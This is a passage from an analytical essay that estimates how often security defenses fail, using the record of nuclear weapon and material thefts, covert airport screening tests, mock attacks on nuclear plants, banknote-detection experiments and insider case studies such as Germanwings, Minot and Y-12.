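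There has been no known theft of a nuclear weapon in the 81 years since 1945. Years are easier to count than attempts, and if the risk were equal every year, the same formula would give an upper bound of 3.6% a year, or 31% for the next decade. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for an observer without prior knowledge gives a probability of 11% for the decade.

Counting weapons as well as years makes the record look longer, but it doesn't lower the bound on the yearly chance of a theft. With 10,000 weapons, the record would cover 810,000 weapon-years, and the bound would fall to about four in a million per weapon per year. Multiplied by 10,000 weapons, that is again nearly 4% a year. These figures also depend on both how good the defenses were and how many people tried to defeat them, and they give the years when a lone sentry guarded weapons the same weight as recent years.

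Experts draw very different conclusions from the absence of a terrorist nuclear explosion. The Belfer Center reports that in 2004 the political scientist Graham Allison put the chance of one within ten years at slightly better than even, and that he later repeated the estimate. Another political scientist, John Mueller, put the odds that any particular attempt would succeed between one in a million and one in three billion. The record is not enough to determine who is right. A constant risk of 50% per decade would still leave a 22% chance of 22 years without an explosion, and Mueller's odds fit the record easily.

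The Belfer report criticizes Mueller for treating closely related steps as independent, including steps that real thieves had not needed, and ignoring the possibility of trying again. It also expresses doubt that probability is the right tool for predicting what a few determined people will do. It credits better security and the disruption of terrorist groups with reducing the risk, and allows for some luck. An explosion requires much more than a theft, so the absence of explosions is even weaker evidence about custody than the absence of thefts.

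### The nearest things to a real test

Some people have shown interest in the weapons. The general who commanded the guards at Russia's nuclear weapon storage sites said that terrorist teams had scouted the sites twice in 2001, and Russia's state newspaper reported two more incidents involving the trains that carry the weapons. A few days after September 11, Belgian police arrested Nizar Trabelsi, an al-Qaeda operative. A court later convicted him of planning to bomb Kleine-Brogel, an air base that reportedly holds American nuclear weapons. He testified that an insider had supplied photographs of the base.

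Peace activists have had more success getting past the fences. In 2010 they entered Kleine-Brogel in Belgium three times, once reaching an area of aircraft vaults, though they and the Belgian authorities disagree about whether nuclear weapons were stored there. In 2018 two American activists cut through the fence at Büchel in Germany and climbed onto an aircraft hangar with radiation detectors. The Belfer Center lists these cases and notes that none is publicly known to have put the weapons at serious risk. They show that a site's outer layer can fail repeatedly without leading to a known theft.

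Insiders also remain a risk. Roecker (2025), in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, describes Ethan Melzer, an American soldier who joined the army to further the aims of an extremist group. In 2020 he leaked the number of guards at a base in Turkey and how they were armed, hoping to cause a mass-casualty attack on his own unit. The base was reportedly Incirlik, another site that houses American nuclear weapons. Roecker does not mention a plan to take a weapon.

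Political crises have tested custody in a different way, by making it unclear who the custodians were or whom they would obey. Bunn summarizes several cases:

- As the Soviet Union broke up, troops fired cannon into a runway to scare off a crowd so that they could fly nuclear weapons out before armed gangs arrived.
- In French Algeria, nobody was sure which group of generals the people in charge of a test device would support. Someone drove its nuclear core across the desert in a Citroën 2CV.
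- In China, radical factions reportedly fought with others for control of important nuclear facilities.
- Pakistan's turmoil has never seriously threatened its nuclear control, according to a study Bunn cites, but militants with apparent inside help have attacked its army headquarters and a naval air base.

Bunn cautions that in most such cases nobody knows how close the state came to losing control, or whether anyone was trying to get a weapon. None of the incidents above is a known attempt to steal one. Someone who generously counted five of them as attempts could conclude only that custody probably stops more than 55% of attempts.

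### Why material leaks and weapons apparently don't

Thieves have stolen nuclear material, though no theft of a weapon is known. Bunn reproduces a list of 18 incidents that governments confirmed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, between 1993 and 2007. Three were accidental losses, and five of the rest involved less than a gram. The largest was a seizure of almost 3 kilograms of HEU in St. Petersburg in 1994. The list totals about 9.1 kilograms of HEU and 0.37 kilograms of plutonium. In a 1992 case not on the list, police recovered 1.5 kilograms of HEU taken from Luch, a Russian research center, according to Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*.

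None of the known thefts yielded enough material for a bomb, although one attempt came close. The last seizure measured in kilograms was three decades ago. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) dates it to 1994, though Bunn's list includes 1.7 kilograms found in Moscow in 1995. The Belfer Center found no publicly known seizures of any size between 2011 and 2018.

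Seizures reveal only the thieves who got caught. In all but one of the cases, nobody has publicly confirmed which site the material came from, and it isn't clear that anyone at the sites noticed the loss. Some sellers said they were offering a sample of a larger stock. In 2011, smugglers in Moldova had 4.4 grams and claimed to have access to 9 kilograms, for which they wanted $31 million.

A site can fail to notice a theft of nuclear material because material can be taken in small amounts, whereas a missing warhead leaves the inventory short by one. Suppose a plant processes 5,000 kilograms of material a year and can measure what goes in and out to within 0.5%. Its records could then be off by 25 kilograms even if nothing had been stolen, so an employee could take a few grams a week without being detected from the records.

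The American accounts show how large such gaps can become. In 1996 the Department of Energy listed 2.8 tons of plutonium as unaccounted for, and it later listed 3.2 tons of HEU. About 0.4 tons of the plutonium turned up when workers cleaned out old buildings. Bunn thinks it very likely that the rest was waste or had never existed, but says the accounting was too poor for anyone ever to know. He is more suspicious of NUMEC, a Pennsylvania company whose records in the 1960s seemed to be short by hundreds of kilograms of HEU. He believes the evidence, on balance, points to theft by senior managers on behalf of Israel. If he is right, that theft was far larger than all the confirmed seizures combined.

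The collapse of the Soviet Union offers the fairest comparison between weapons and material, because the same impoverished state held both and the staff in charge of each could have used the money. Material was stolen repeatedly, but no weapon is known to have been. One explanation is better custody. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a single department of the Defense Ministry controlled the weapons, its troops were privileged and carefully selected, and its accounting was primitive but reasonably reliable. The army had also brought all its tactical weapons back to Russia by May 1992. Another explanation is that a worker can carry a few grams of uranium out of a plant, while nobody can do that with part of a warhead. Poverty and disorder were therefore not enough to produce a known weapon theft, but it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference was due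 to the guards.

Ordinary radioactive sources, such as those in hospital machines and industrial gauges, are even easier to steal. They cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but some could be used in a "dirty bomb" that spreads contamination. The IAEA recorded 4,626 incidents with nuclear or other radioactive material between 1993 and 2025, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Most were cases such as improper disposal, while 730 were thefts or attempted thefts. Almost 55% of those 730 happened during transport, and in the last decade the share was nearly 70%.

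The IAEA estimates that there are 20 million shipments of such material a year. At that volume, about 400 thefts in transport over 33 years would be one for every 1.6 million shipments. The rate is low mostly because few people want to steal items such as moisture gauges, so it is weak evidence of good security. Countries also report incidents voluntarily, so the true rate may be higher. The material was still missing in more than 59% of the thefts in transport, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Authorities try harder to recover dangerous sources. The IAEA (2019) describes the recovery rate for the three most dangerous of its five categories as high, whereas most cases in the other two have no follow-up report of a recovery.

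| | Nuclear weapons | Plutonium and HEU | Other radioactive sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they are | Nine states' arsenals, some on allied bases | 22 countries | More than 150 countries |
| What a thief can take | A whole weapon | Any amount, down to less than a gram | A whole device, often portable |
| Sign of a theft | An item is missing | A discrepancy, perhaps within measurement error | An item is missing, if anyone checks |
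| Movement | Occasional, under guard | Between plants, stores and reactors | Most of some 20 million shipments a year |
| Known thefts | None | About 20 | Most of 730 thefts and attempts since 1993 |

Weapons have the advantage in every row, so the table cannot show which difference matters most. Transport seems to matter in all three columns, since the Belfer Center considers it the most vulnerable stage in a nuclear weapon's life too. Governments can change some of these conditions. Over the past two decades, 25 countries have got rid of all their HEU or separated plutonium, according to NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material*, and dozens of facilities no longer need protection against theft of these materials. But as of July 2026, the fate of Iran's highly enriched material was still uncertain, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup,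 May and June 2026*.

### Complacency

A long record without a theft can also weaken the defenses that prevented one. Bunn describes the history of American nuclear security as long periods of complacency interrupted by shocks. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission had no rules for how private companies should guard bomb material, because it assumed they would protect anything so valuable. One plant that held enough plutonium for many bombs had a single guard by day and none at night. Official reports include a photograph of 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium on an unguarded dolly at an airport.

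The losses at NUMEC and another plant led to better accounting. After terrorists attacked the 1972 Munich Olympics, Congress held hearings, and in 1973 the commission imposed new security rules. By the end of the decade, regulators required sites to withstand a specified attack and had begun to test them with mock assaults. In the 1980s the Department of Energy spent an estimated $1.5 billion on improvements, but a few years later its budgets were falling and its security managers were warning that they couldn't adequately protect weapons and materials. The attacks of September 2001 started another cycle of improvement and decline.

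Operators resisted each improvement, and Bunn found no apparent connection between how satisfied they were with existing security and how good it was. The industry objected even when the commission first asked for a couple of armed guards on shipments of HEU and plutonium. This attitude is a problem for any estimate based on a clean record, because the formula assumes that p is constant. If managers treat each year without a known theft as a reason to spend less on security, p rises even as the clean record gets longer.

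Roecker writes that another quiet period is under way, with attention to nuclear security at its lowest in decades. His organization, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, compiles an index that for the first time shows conditions deteriorating in the countries with the greatest responsibility for nuclear material. He cites growing stocks of plutonium, less openness and more political violence, and says progress against insider threats has stalled.

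Bunn proposes several ways to reduce complacency without waiting for a disaster. In one, devised by a former US intelligence officer, a small undercover team would try to buy material for a bomb. A successful purchase would reveal a leak to the government. If the team failed, terrorists would probably fail too, and the number of attempts would at last be known. After fifty independent failures, the 95% upper bound on the team's chance of success on each attempt would be 5.8%. Bunn adds that the team would have to avoid suggesting that a market for stolen material exists, since that could encourage more thefts.

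## Deliberate tests: how often single layers fail

Testers who play the attacker, like Bunn's undercover buyers, know how many attempts they made, so they can measure what share were stopped. Records of real attacks seldom allow this. Government inspectors have run such tests at airport checkpoints and nuclear plants, and psychologists have run similar experiments with counterfeit banknotes. None of the defenses tested came close to perfect, and some did very badly.

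### Airport checkpoints

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens passengers at about 450 US airports. The inspector general of its parent department, Homeland Security, sends auditors to test it covertly. They completed eight such audits of passenger and baggage screening between 2004 and mid-2016, according to *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth, 2016).

In the 2015 round, auditors with no special knowledge or training ran multiple tests at eight airports of different sizes, some with private screeners. Inspector general John Roth told Congress that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across every airport (*TSA*, Roth, 2015). He blamed equipment, procedures and human error.

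The department classifies the failure rates, but officials told ABC News that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. Screeners therefore stopped about 4% of attempts, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 12%, which is low even allowing for the small sample. The TSA already had similar results from its own covert tests, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

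Auditors tried again in 2017 with mock knives, guns and explosives (Fortune, 2017). *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said screening had failed more than half the time. When the reporters suggested 80%, the source said they were "in the ballpark". An 80% failure rate would mean screening succeeded 20% of the time, up from 4% in the earlier round, but outsiders don't know whether the two rounds were equally difficult.

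The TSA tests itself far more often. In *Aviation Security* (2019), the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, analyzed about 15,600 of these tests from late 2016 to early 2018. It compared the results airport staff and headquarters staff got when running the same test, and concluded that the TSA could not vouch for the quality of the data. The largest sample is therefore not the most reliable, and its detection rates are secret.

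Finding weaknesses has not always led to fixing them. Roth's office reported in 2014 that checked-bag screening had not improved since 2009, despite more than $550 million of investment. GAO found that TSA inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities since 2015 to a new process for fixing them, and the process had formally resolved none by September 2018.

### Leaky checkpoints and rare hijackings

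Hijackings and bombings stayed rare even though checkpoints missed most test items, partly because an attacker has to defeat other layers too. In *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, Stewart and Mueller (2018) apply their earlier method to a passenger with a bomb. They assume that the checkpoint stops 30% of the plots that reach it and that all 18 layers together stop 93%. The total would fall to 90.6% if the checkpoint stopped only 5%, and to 90.1% if it stopped nothing.

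The inputs are again judgments, since Stewart and Mueller chose phrases such as "probably not" and converted them into percentages. The 18 layers also include a 35% chance that the bomb is defective and a 50% chance that the aircraft survives the explosion, neither of which is a security measure. The other 16 layers alone stop about 79% of plots. The bomb and aircraft layers would not help against hijackers, who face the cockpit door instead.

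Setting the checkpoint to zero in the model also differs from abolishing it, because the model keeps the later layers fixed. In reality, attackers who didn't have to hide anything could bring more reliable weapons, so some of the later layers would get worse too.

Roth would probably object more strongly. He told Congress it would be misleading to imply that his tests did not reflect how effective aviation security is as a whole. That claim goes too far, because the tests ended at the checkpoint and did not involve cockpit doors or passengers. But he also reported that auditors had found some layers "simply missing", and a calculation that multiplies probabilities across 18 layers assumes that all of them are present.

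Even if the model is right, the layers can explain the record only if attackers are also rare. In 2015 the TSA screened about 1.8 million passengers a day, which would be 6.6 billion over ten years. Stewart and Mueller estimate that a bomber who arrives at the airport undetected still fails 88% of the time. If one passenger in 100 million were such a bomber, there would be about 66 attempts in ten years, and the chance that all of them failed would be less than one in 4,000. If it were one in a billion, that chance would be about 43%. Stewart and Mueller counted no successful terrorist attacks on US airliners from 2001 to 2018, which suggests that serious attackers at checkpoints are extremely rare. They add that the authorities stop most terrorist plots well before anyone gets to an airport.

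Checkpoints may also deter people who overestimate them. Suppose an attacker thinks a checkpoint is equally likely to stop 5% or 75% of weapons. For a single attempt, that amounts to a 40% chance of being caught. By the deterrence condition given earlier, this is enough to deter the attacker if failure would be 1.5 times as bad as success would be good. If the attacker knew the true rate was 5%, failure would have to be 19 times as bad. Teams face worse odds than individuals. If screeners have an independent 20% chance of catching each of five hijackers, all five get through about a third of the time.

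Nobody has measured what would-be attackers believe about checkpoints. The 2015 leak publicized that screeners had missed 96% of test items, and no visible wave of attacks followed. This is weak evidence that fear of the checkpoint was not mainly what deterred attackers, though the TSA changed its training and procedures at about the same time.

### Mock attacks on nuclear sites

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stages mock armed attacks at every US nuclear power plant once every three years, and at two fuel facilities that handle material usable in bombs. None of these sites stores nuclear weapons, so the results are only indirect evidence about weapon custody.

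The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the procedure used in 2025. Inspectors study the site and its guards, run drills on a model, and design attacks with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. At a power plant, a mock force then tries to reach enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Both sides use simulated weapons, while a separate shift of guards provides the plant's actual security.

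The NRC held 33 of these exercises at 18 sites in 2025 and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. In a marginal exercise, the attackers "destroy" some but not all of their target equipment. If the marginal exercise counts as a stop, the guards stopped 94% of the attacks, with a 95% range of 80% to 99%.

Guards failed in eight exercises from 2018 to 2025, never more than two a year. If the other years had about as many exercises as 2025, the failure rate was around 3%. The rate per site is higher because most sites face two attacks. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, puts it at 5% to 10% of plants a year. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter rules.

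Guards did much worse in the 1990s. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants, and at 27 of them the mock attackers achieved their objective. The improvement since then looks real, especially because the NRC increased the size of the assumed attacking force after 2001. Exactly how much guards have improved is uncertain, because the older figure counts plants rather than exercises and the NRC has since redesigned the program.

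### Telling fake banknotes from genuine ones

Experiments with banknotes measure two kinds of error, because a person who rejects every note will catch every fake. In *Finding counterfeited banknotes* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2020), members of the Dutch public and central bank experts judged 60 euro notes. Twenty were counterfeits that had each fooled at least one person in real life. The researchers scored people's ability to tell the difference as

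d′ = z(share of fakes rejected) − z(share of genuine notes rejected),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and the researchers treat 1.25 as reasonably good.

The public scored about 0.9 after seeing a note on a screen for half a second, and 0.6 after touching one for about a second while blindfolded. People who could see and feel the note scored about 1.8 with one second and 2.4 with up to ten seconds. A score of 2.4 means rejecting 88% of fakes and wrongly rejecting 12% of genuine notes, if both errors are equally common. Experts did better than the public. In an earlier Canadian experiment cited by van der Horst and colleagues, cashiers had a detection rate of 92% with sight and touch, 87% with sight alone and 74% with touch alone.

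Other experiments were harder. In *Strategic Eye Movements are Used to Support Object Authentication*, 26 British adults looked at 35 notes without touching them. They rejected 65% of the fakes and 14.5% of the genuine notes. In *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2021), 422 Dutch adults saw pictures of notes for one second each. Each fake was a genuine note with one counterfeit feature. The average score was only 0.39 on notes without an added visual cue.

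These rates would be useless in a shop, because nearly all the notes there are genuine. The table shows what a person with a score of 2.4 could achieve at different levels of suspicion if one note in 80,000 is fake, as Judson estimates for the United States. The figures depend on the normal curve still holding for very rare errors.

| Genuine notes rejected | Fakes caught | Genuine notes rejected for each fake caught |
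|---|---|---|
| 12% | 88% | about 10,000 |
| 1% | 53% | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 25% | about 330 |
| 0.01% | 9% | about 85 |

Cashiers who reject many genuine notes would lose customers, so they have to work near the bottom of the table, where most fakes get through. People in the 2021 experiment by van der Horst and colleagues caught more fakes when told to expect more, but they also rejected more genuine notes. In a study by other researchers, people searching images missed the target over four times as often when only 1% of images contained it as when half did. Between 6% and 50% of the notes in the banknote experiments were fake, so people probably catch a smaller share in daily life, where fakes are rarer. In one Dutch survey, 70% of respondents said they had not deliberately checked a note in five years.

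Later checks also catch a smaller share of fakes than the first, because the obvious ones are removed early. When shown one of these obvious fakes on a screen, members of the public recognized it 88% of the time. Banks and machines therefore probably contribute more than shoppers to how quickly counterfeits disappear.

### What tests distort

Defenders often know that a test is coming. The nuclear plants that failed in the 1990s had strengthened their security before the tests, according to Lyman. More recently, plants have had two weeks between the inspectors' planning visit and the mock attack, and their staff have received the attack plan so that they can organize the simulation. Covert tests avoid this problem only if the defenders aren't warned. Defense Daily reports that a message on a TSA network once described two testers to airports. A TSA official tried to recall the message within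 14 minutes but never told the inspector general, who later found that the message had compromised the testing.

Whoever chooses the scenarios also influences the result. GAO found that one of the TSA's two testing offices chose which threats to try based largely on its officials' judgment instead of the agency's risk assessments. Nuclear plant owners can challenge any part of a scenario they consider unrealistic or more severe than the attack they must be able to defeat. The industry also manages the mock attackers, although inspectors and military advisers oversee them, according to an NRC background paper. The NRC has never required plants to defend against attacks by aircraft or drones, so a 94% stopping rate does not cover those.

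Testers can be better or worse than real attackers. Roth's untrained auditors may have been less capable than a terrorist group that had prepared for months, in which case 4% is too generous to the defense. But auditors have little to fear from being caught, so they may not look nervous. In 1999 a customs officer stopped Ahmed Ressam, who planned to bomb Los Angeles airport, because of how he was acting. The nuclear exercises, like the RTCA cockpit trials, use attackers who are probably more skilled than most terrorists, but safety rules and pauses constrain both sides. King (2026), the NRC's executive director, acknowledges in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* that such artificial conditions can skew performance.

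Secrecy makes these test results hard to check. Roth thought classifying the checkpoint results was justified because they could help attackers. But the public then learns only what someone chooses to leak, and shocking numbers are more likely to leak than reassuring ones. Secrecy can also keep failures from being fixed. In November 2025, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the inspector general issued a report on a new round of checkpoint tests. The department had classified a key finding as top secret and allowed only 13 people to see it, none of them TSA leaders. Almost five months later, the TSA had not formally responded to the report.

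The nuclear results have been more open, but that will soon change. In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that plant owners should help write the scenarios, and that after 2028 the NRC should only observe one exercise that the plant conducts (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). King's staff had recommended two exercises per inspection, partly because a single one can end quickly or test only one line of attack. The staff also plan to use an industry-developed scoring method that limits how complex a scenario can be.

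Jeremy Groom, an NRC official interviewed in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), argues that owners know their plants best and will make the exercises more realistic. He also expects both sides to learn more once they stop worrying about who won. Lyman replies that owners who run their own tests have too many opportunities to bias them, and notes that the head of the 1990s program dismissed a similar proposal as "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". Groom may be right that both sides will learn more, but a test that owners help to design is weaker evidence of how often a plant's defenses stop attackers. The NRC is also dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective", so its annual report to Congress will no longer include a count of failed exercises.

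## Case reports: failures through insiders and trusted staff

Most testers assume that the defender's own people will do their jobs. Investigations of real failures show what happens when someone with authorized access betrays the organization, is tricked or stops checking. Four well-documented cases come from aviation, banknotes and nuclear security, the same fields as the successes.

### A pilot behind a locked door

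On March 24, 2015, a Germanwings airliner flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. France's air accident investigator, the BEA (2016), reconstructed the flight from its recorders. Less than half a minute after the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, changed the target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting. During the ten-minute descent, the recorder picked up the buzzer that requests entry, calls on the interphone, knocking and finally violent blows on the door.

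The lock worked as designed. In case the pilots lose consciousness, the cabin crew can enter an emergency code that opens the cockpit door after 15 seconds if nobody inside responds. A conscious pilot can refuse entry with a switch that disables the keypad for five minutes and can be used again. Pilots need this override in case a hijacker forces a flight attendant to reveal the code. But someone has to have final control of the lock, and that person can misuse it.

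Medical checks should have kept Lubitz out of the cockpit. He had suffered from severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would lapse if the depression returned. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor referred him for hospital treatment for a possible psychosis. Three sick notes from February and March never reached the airline. Between examinations, the system relied on pilots to report their own illnesses, and Lubitz had financial reasons not to. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training, and his only insurance against losing his license would pay a single sum of €58,799. His doctors did not alert the authorities either, because confidentiality rules were unclear, according to Flying's *Germanwings Final Report Released*.

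Lubitz had rehearsed on the flight to Barcelona that morning, repeatedly selecting an altitude of 100 feet while the captain was out of the cockpit. The plane was already descending normally, so the settings did not affect its path, and French controllers' screens did not display them.

The BEA made eleven recommendations on mental health evaluation, medical confidentiality and support for pilots. European authorities also recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times.

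### A printer with genuine plates

A company that prints banknotes has similar power, because it already has the plates, paper and inks that forgers struggle to get. In December 1924, associates of the Portuguese swindler Artur Alves Reis approached Waterlow and Sons, a London firm that held the plates for Portugal's 500-escudo note. Wigan (2004), in *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis*, describes how they used forged contracts to order notes in the name of the Bank of Portugal. The notes were supposedly for a loan to Angola, then a Portuguese colony. Reis's group claimed that the Bank's directors were so divided over the loan that Waterlow must deal only with the group.

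Waterlow asked the Bank's governor for authorization, but it gave the request to one of Reis's associates to deliver, and Reis forged the governor's reply.

Because the notes came from genuine plates, a cashier examining one carefully would have found nothing wrong. Duplicate serial numbers could have exposed them, but the Bank had no department responsible for preventing duplicates. Reis's group spent 200,000 of the notes, worth 0.88% of Portugal's GDP. Bull (1997), in *Alves Reis and the Portuguese Bank Note Scandal of 1925*, estimates that the illicit notes made up about 16.5% of all banknotes in circulation, or 165,000 ppm, compared with 470 ppm in Canada's 2004 counterfeiting crisis.

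A Lisbon newspaper revealed the fraud on December 5, 1925. The Bank withdrew the whole series and exchanged unauthorized notes along with genuine ones, because people could not easily tell them apart. It later recovered part of its loss from Waterlow in the British courts.

### Warheads that nobody checked

In August 2007 the US Air Force was moving cruise missiles from its base at Minot, North Dakota, to Barksdale in Louisiana. Staff at Minot were supposed to remove the nuclear warheads first. For a flight on August 30, they had removed the warheads from one set of six missiles but not the other. Planners had replaced one set with another without correcting the documents that crews used every day, according to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

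The crew that opened the storage shelter should have caught the mistake. To identify the payload, someone has to shine a flashlight through a small window in each missile and read a label. Checking a shelter should take about 45 minutes, but the crew towed the missiles out 22 minutes after opening this one. Raaberg, in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation*, also found that a colleague had phoned to warn that her shop had not prepared these missiles. The man who took the call looked at the schedules, which were wrong, and asked the crew, who said the missiles were due to go. He let the move continue without having the missiles checked.

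The towing crew, the aircraft's crew chief and the aircrew should also have verified the payload, but none did so properly. The navigator looked at only one of the twelve missiles, and it was on the wing carrying the inert set. At Barksdale, the bomber stood unguarded for nine hours before a crew there looked through the windows and discovered six warheads, according to *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012).

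Raaberg wrote that the supervisors and schedulers "trusted each other, but never verified the information they received." Four checks failed together because everyone believed the missiles were inert, which made this a common-cause failure. Nobody stole anything, and the aircrew could not have armed or launched the missiles, although they could have dropped them in an emergency. But the warheads would have been far easier for a thief to reach on an unguarded plane than in a guarded shelter.

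The safeguards had weakened over many years. Crews had once signed for each weapon by serial number at every handover. The Air Force still required this for the warheads of long-range missiles but had dropped it for bomber weapons. At Minot, the signs and orange cones that marked inert missiles had been reduced to a sheet of paper. When the Defense Science Board interviewed other crews, some did not think "verify" meant physically looking.

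Inspections had not revealed the problem. Minot had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996 and failed one, and Raaberg saw no trend in the results that pointed to the incident. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Board's study, told the Senate that the inspections had become too limited to show whether units were ready, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

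The Board recommended bringing back signatures and serial numbers, storing nuclear and inert missiles separately, and making inspections more thorough. The Air Force relieved several commanders and later created a separate command for its nuclear forces.

### Alarms that guards ignored

According to Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, a building at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee holds enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences around the building and hammered on its wall. They had no inside help, but the guards' failures helped them almost as much as an accomplice could have.

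The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes how guards responded when the alarms went off. One guard checked the area with a movable camera and missed the intruders, although they were in the picture. Another silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive did not notice the protesters until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

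The sensors detected the intruders, but nobody properly investigated the alarms. A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. A new detection system was also producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, so guards had come to expect alarms to be false. Managers received a daily list of broken equipment but never worked out how the combined outages affected security.

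Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year, and senior officials considered it one of the better sites. These officials relied largely on reports based on the contractors' self-assessments. The Office of Inspector General concluded that their confidence was unjustified and may have led to complacency.

Even the test results behind Y-12's reputation were doubtful. Bunn and Sagan recount that the guards' employer earned $2.2 million in bonuses for performance in mock attacks up to 2003. Its managers had told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. A month after the 2012 break-in, an inspector found a copy of a guards' test in a patrol vehicle the day before the guards were due to take it. Many employees had received the test and its answers. Investigators found no evidence of an attempt to cheat but doubted some of the testimony, according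 to Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012).

The protesters never got inside the building, so the incident does not show that thieves could have taken the uranium. Afterwards the site repaired its cameras, reduced false alarms and added barriers. The guards' employer canceled a plan to cut 70 jobs.

### Are these cases typical?

The Germanwings and Portuguese cases show that a chokepoint gives great power to whoever controls it. The harder it is to force a door or copy a banknote, the more an attacker gains by becoming or deceiving the person in charge of it. At Minot and Waterlow, people took someone's word for something they could have checked. At Minot and Y-12, long periods without a disaster made skipped checks seem harmless.

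Bunn and Sagan found similar mistakes in armies, intelligence agencies, banks and other organizations. Managers often believe that insider threats are a problem only elsewhere, and staff overlook clear warning signs. In one study of computer sabotage by insiders, 97% of the saboteurs had already worried supervisors or coworkers. In the Germanwings case, by contrast, none of the pilots and instructors whom investigators interviewed had noticed anything wrong with Lubitz, but his doctors knew he was unwell.

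The four cases are also less typical because none involves an employee who steals. Insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, and Bunn and Sagan think insiders were probably behind the others too. In one database, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Bunn and Sagan quote a security expert who considers careless employees a greater threat than malicious ones, but this is a judgment rather than a count of incidents.

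Bunn and Sagan chose their examples because something had gone wrong, and the same is true of the four cases here. Nobody knows how often crews skipped a check and the missiles turned out to be inert. Case reports can therefore show how defenses fail, but not how often. Bunn and Sagan also expect that secrecy has hidden some serious cases from them.

In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, Sagan argues that insider incidents are unlikely on any given day but likely over time. Small daily risks do add up, but no collection of cases could establish the daily probability needed to calculate the total risk.

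### Remedies and their costs

Separation of duties means that nobody can both request an action and confirm it. Reis in effect did both, because Waterlow sent its question to the Bank through his associates. Getting the Bank's answer through a channel he didn't control would have stopped him, though it would have caused some delay and perhaps offended a customer.

But dividing work can leave gaps. At Y-12, one contractor maintained the cameras and alarms while another employed the guards, and the two contractors had conflicting priorities. The government responded by putting the guards under the first contractor. That made responsibility clearer but left one fewer independent organization to point out problems.

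An independent inventory compares the actual items with records that someone else keeps. Minot's controllers could have learned from a database that the missiles still contained warheads, but they did not consult it. The Bank of Portugal could have searched for duplicate serial numbers. Such checks take time, so organizations are tempted to drop them. Crews at Minot had begun hooking up the trailer during the initial check to speed up the work. Adding inspections is also a burden. Three and a half years after the Minot incident, another Defense Science Board review found progress but recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units, according to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*.

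A second person makes it harder for an insider to act alone, but two people can share a mistaken belief, as the crews at Minot did. Criminals can also coerce both. In 2004, robbers stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to open the vault together, by taking the managers' families hostage. (Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part, but he was acquitted.)

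Insiders can also conspire. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. If nuclear sites were similar, a rule that stopped every lone insider would still leave about a tenth of the crimes. In 1998 a group of insiders at a Russian weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a conspiracy of insiders as a highly credible threat.

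On the Germanwings flight, a second person in the cockpit could have unlocked the door by hand, unless Lubitz had overpowered them. After the crash, European authorities recommended a two-person rule, under which a flight attendant typically steps in when a pilot leaves. Germany's pilots' union said the rule's risks "outweigh any supposed improvements in security", according to The Express Tribune. The door can stay open longer while the pilot and attendant change places, and the rule gives many more employees access to the cockpit.

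In 2016 the European aviation regulator relaxed its advice and let airlines decide after assessing the risks themselves. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule the following year. It is hard to say whether that was a mistake, because pilots who crash deliberately and attackers who rush an open door are both too rare for anyone to compare the risks with confidence.

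## Comparisons: which conditions separate near-perfect from leaky defenses

Case reports explain individual failures, but not why some defenses fail much less often than others. Comparing a near-perfect defense with a similar but leaky one might show why. Ideally, the two would differ in only one of the three candidate conditions: few targets, easy verification or a physical chokepoint. Real pairs differ in several ways at once, so comparing them is more useful for ruling out explanations than for proving one.

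### Banknotes, consumer goods and medicines

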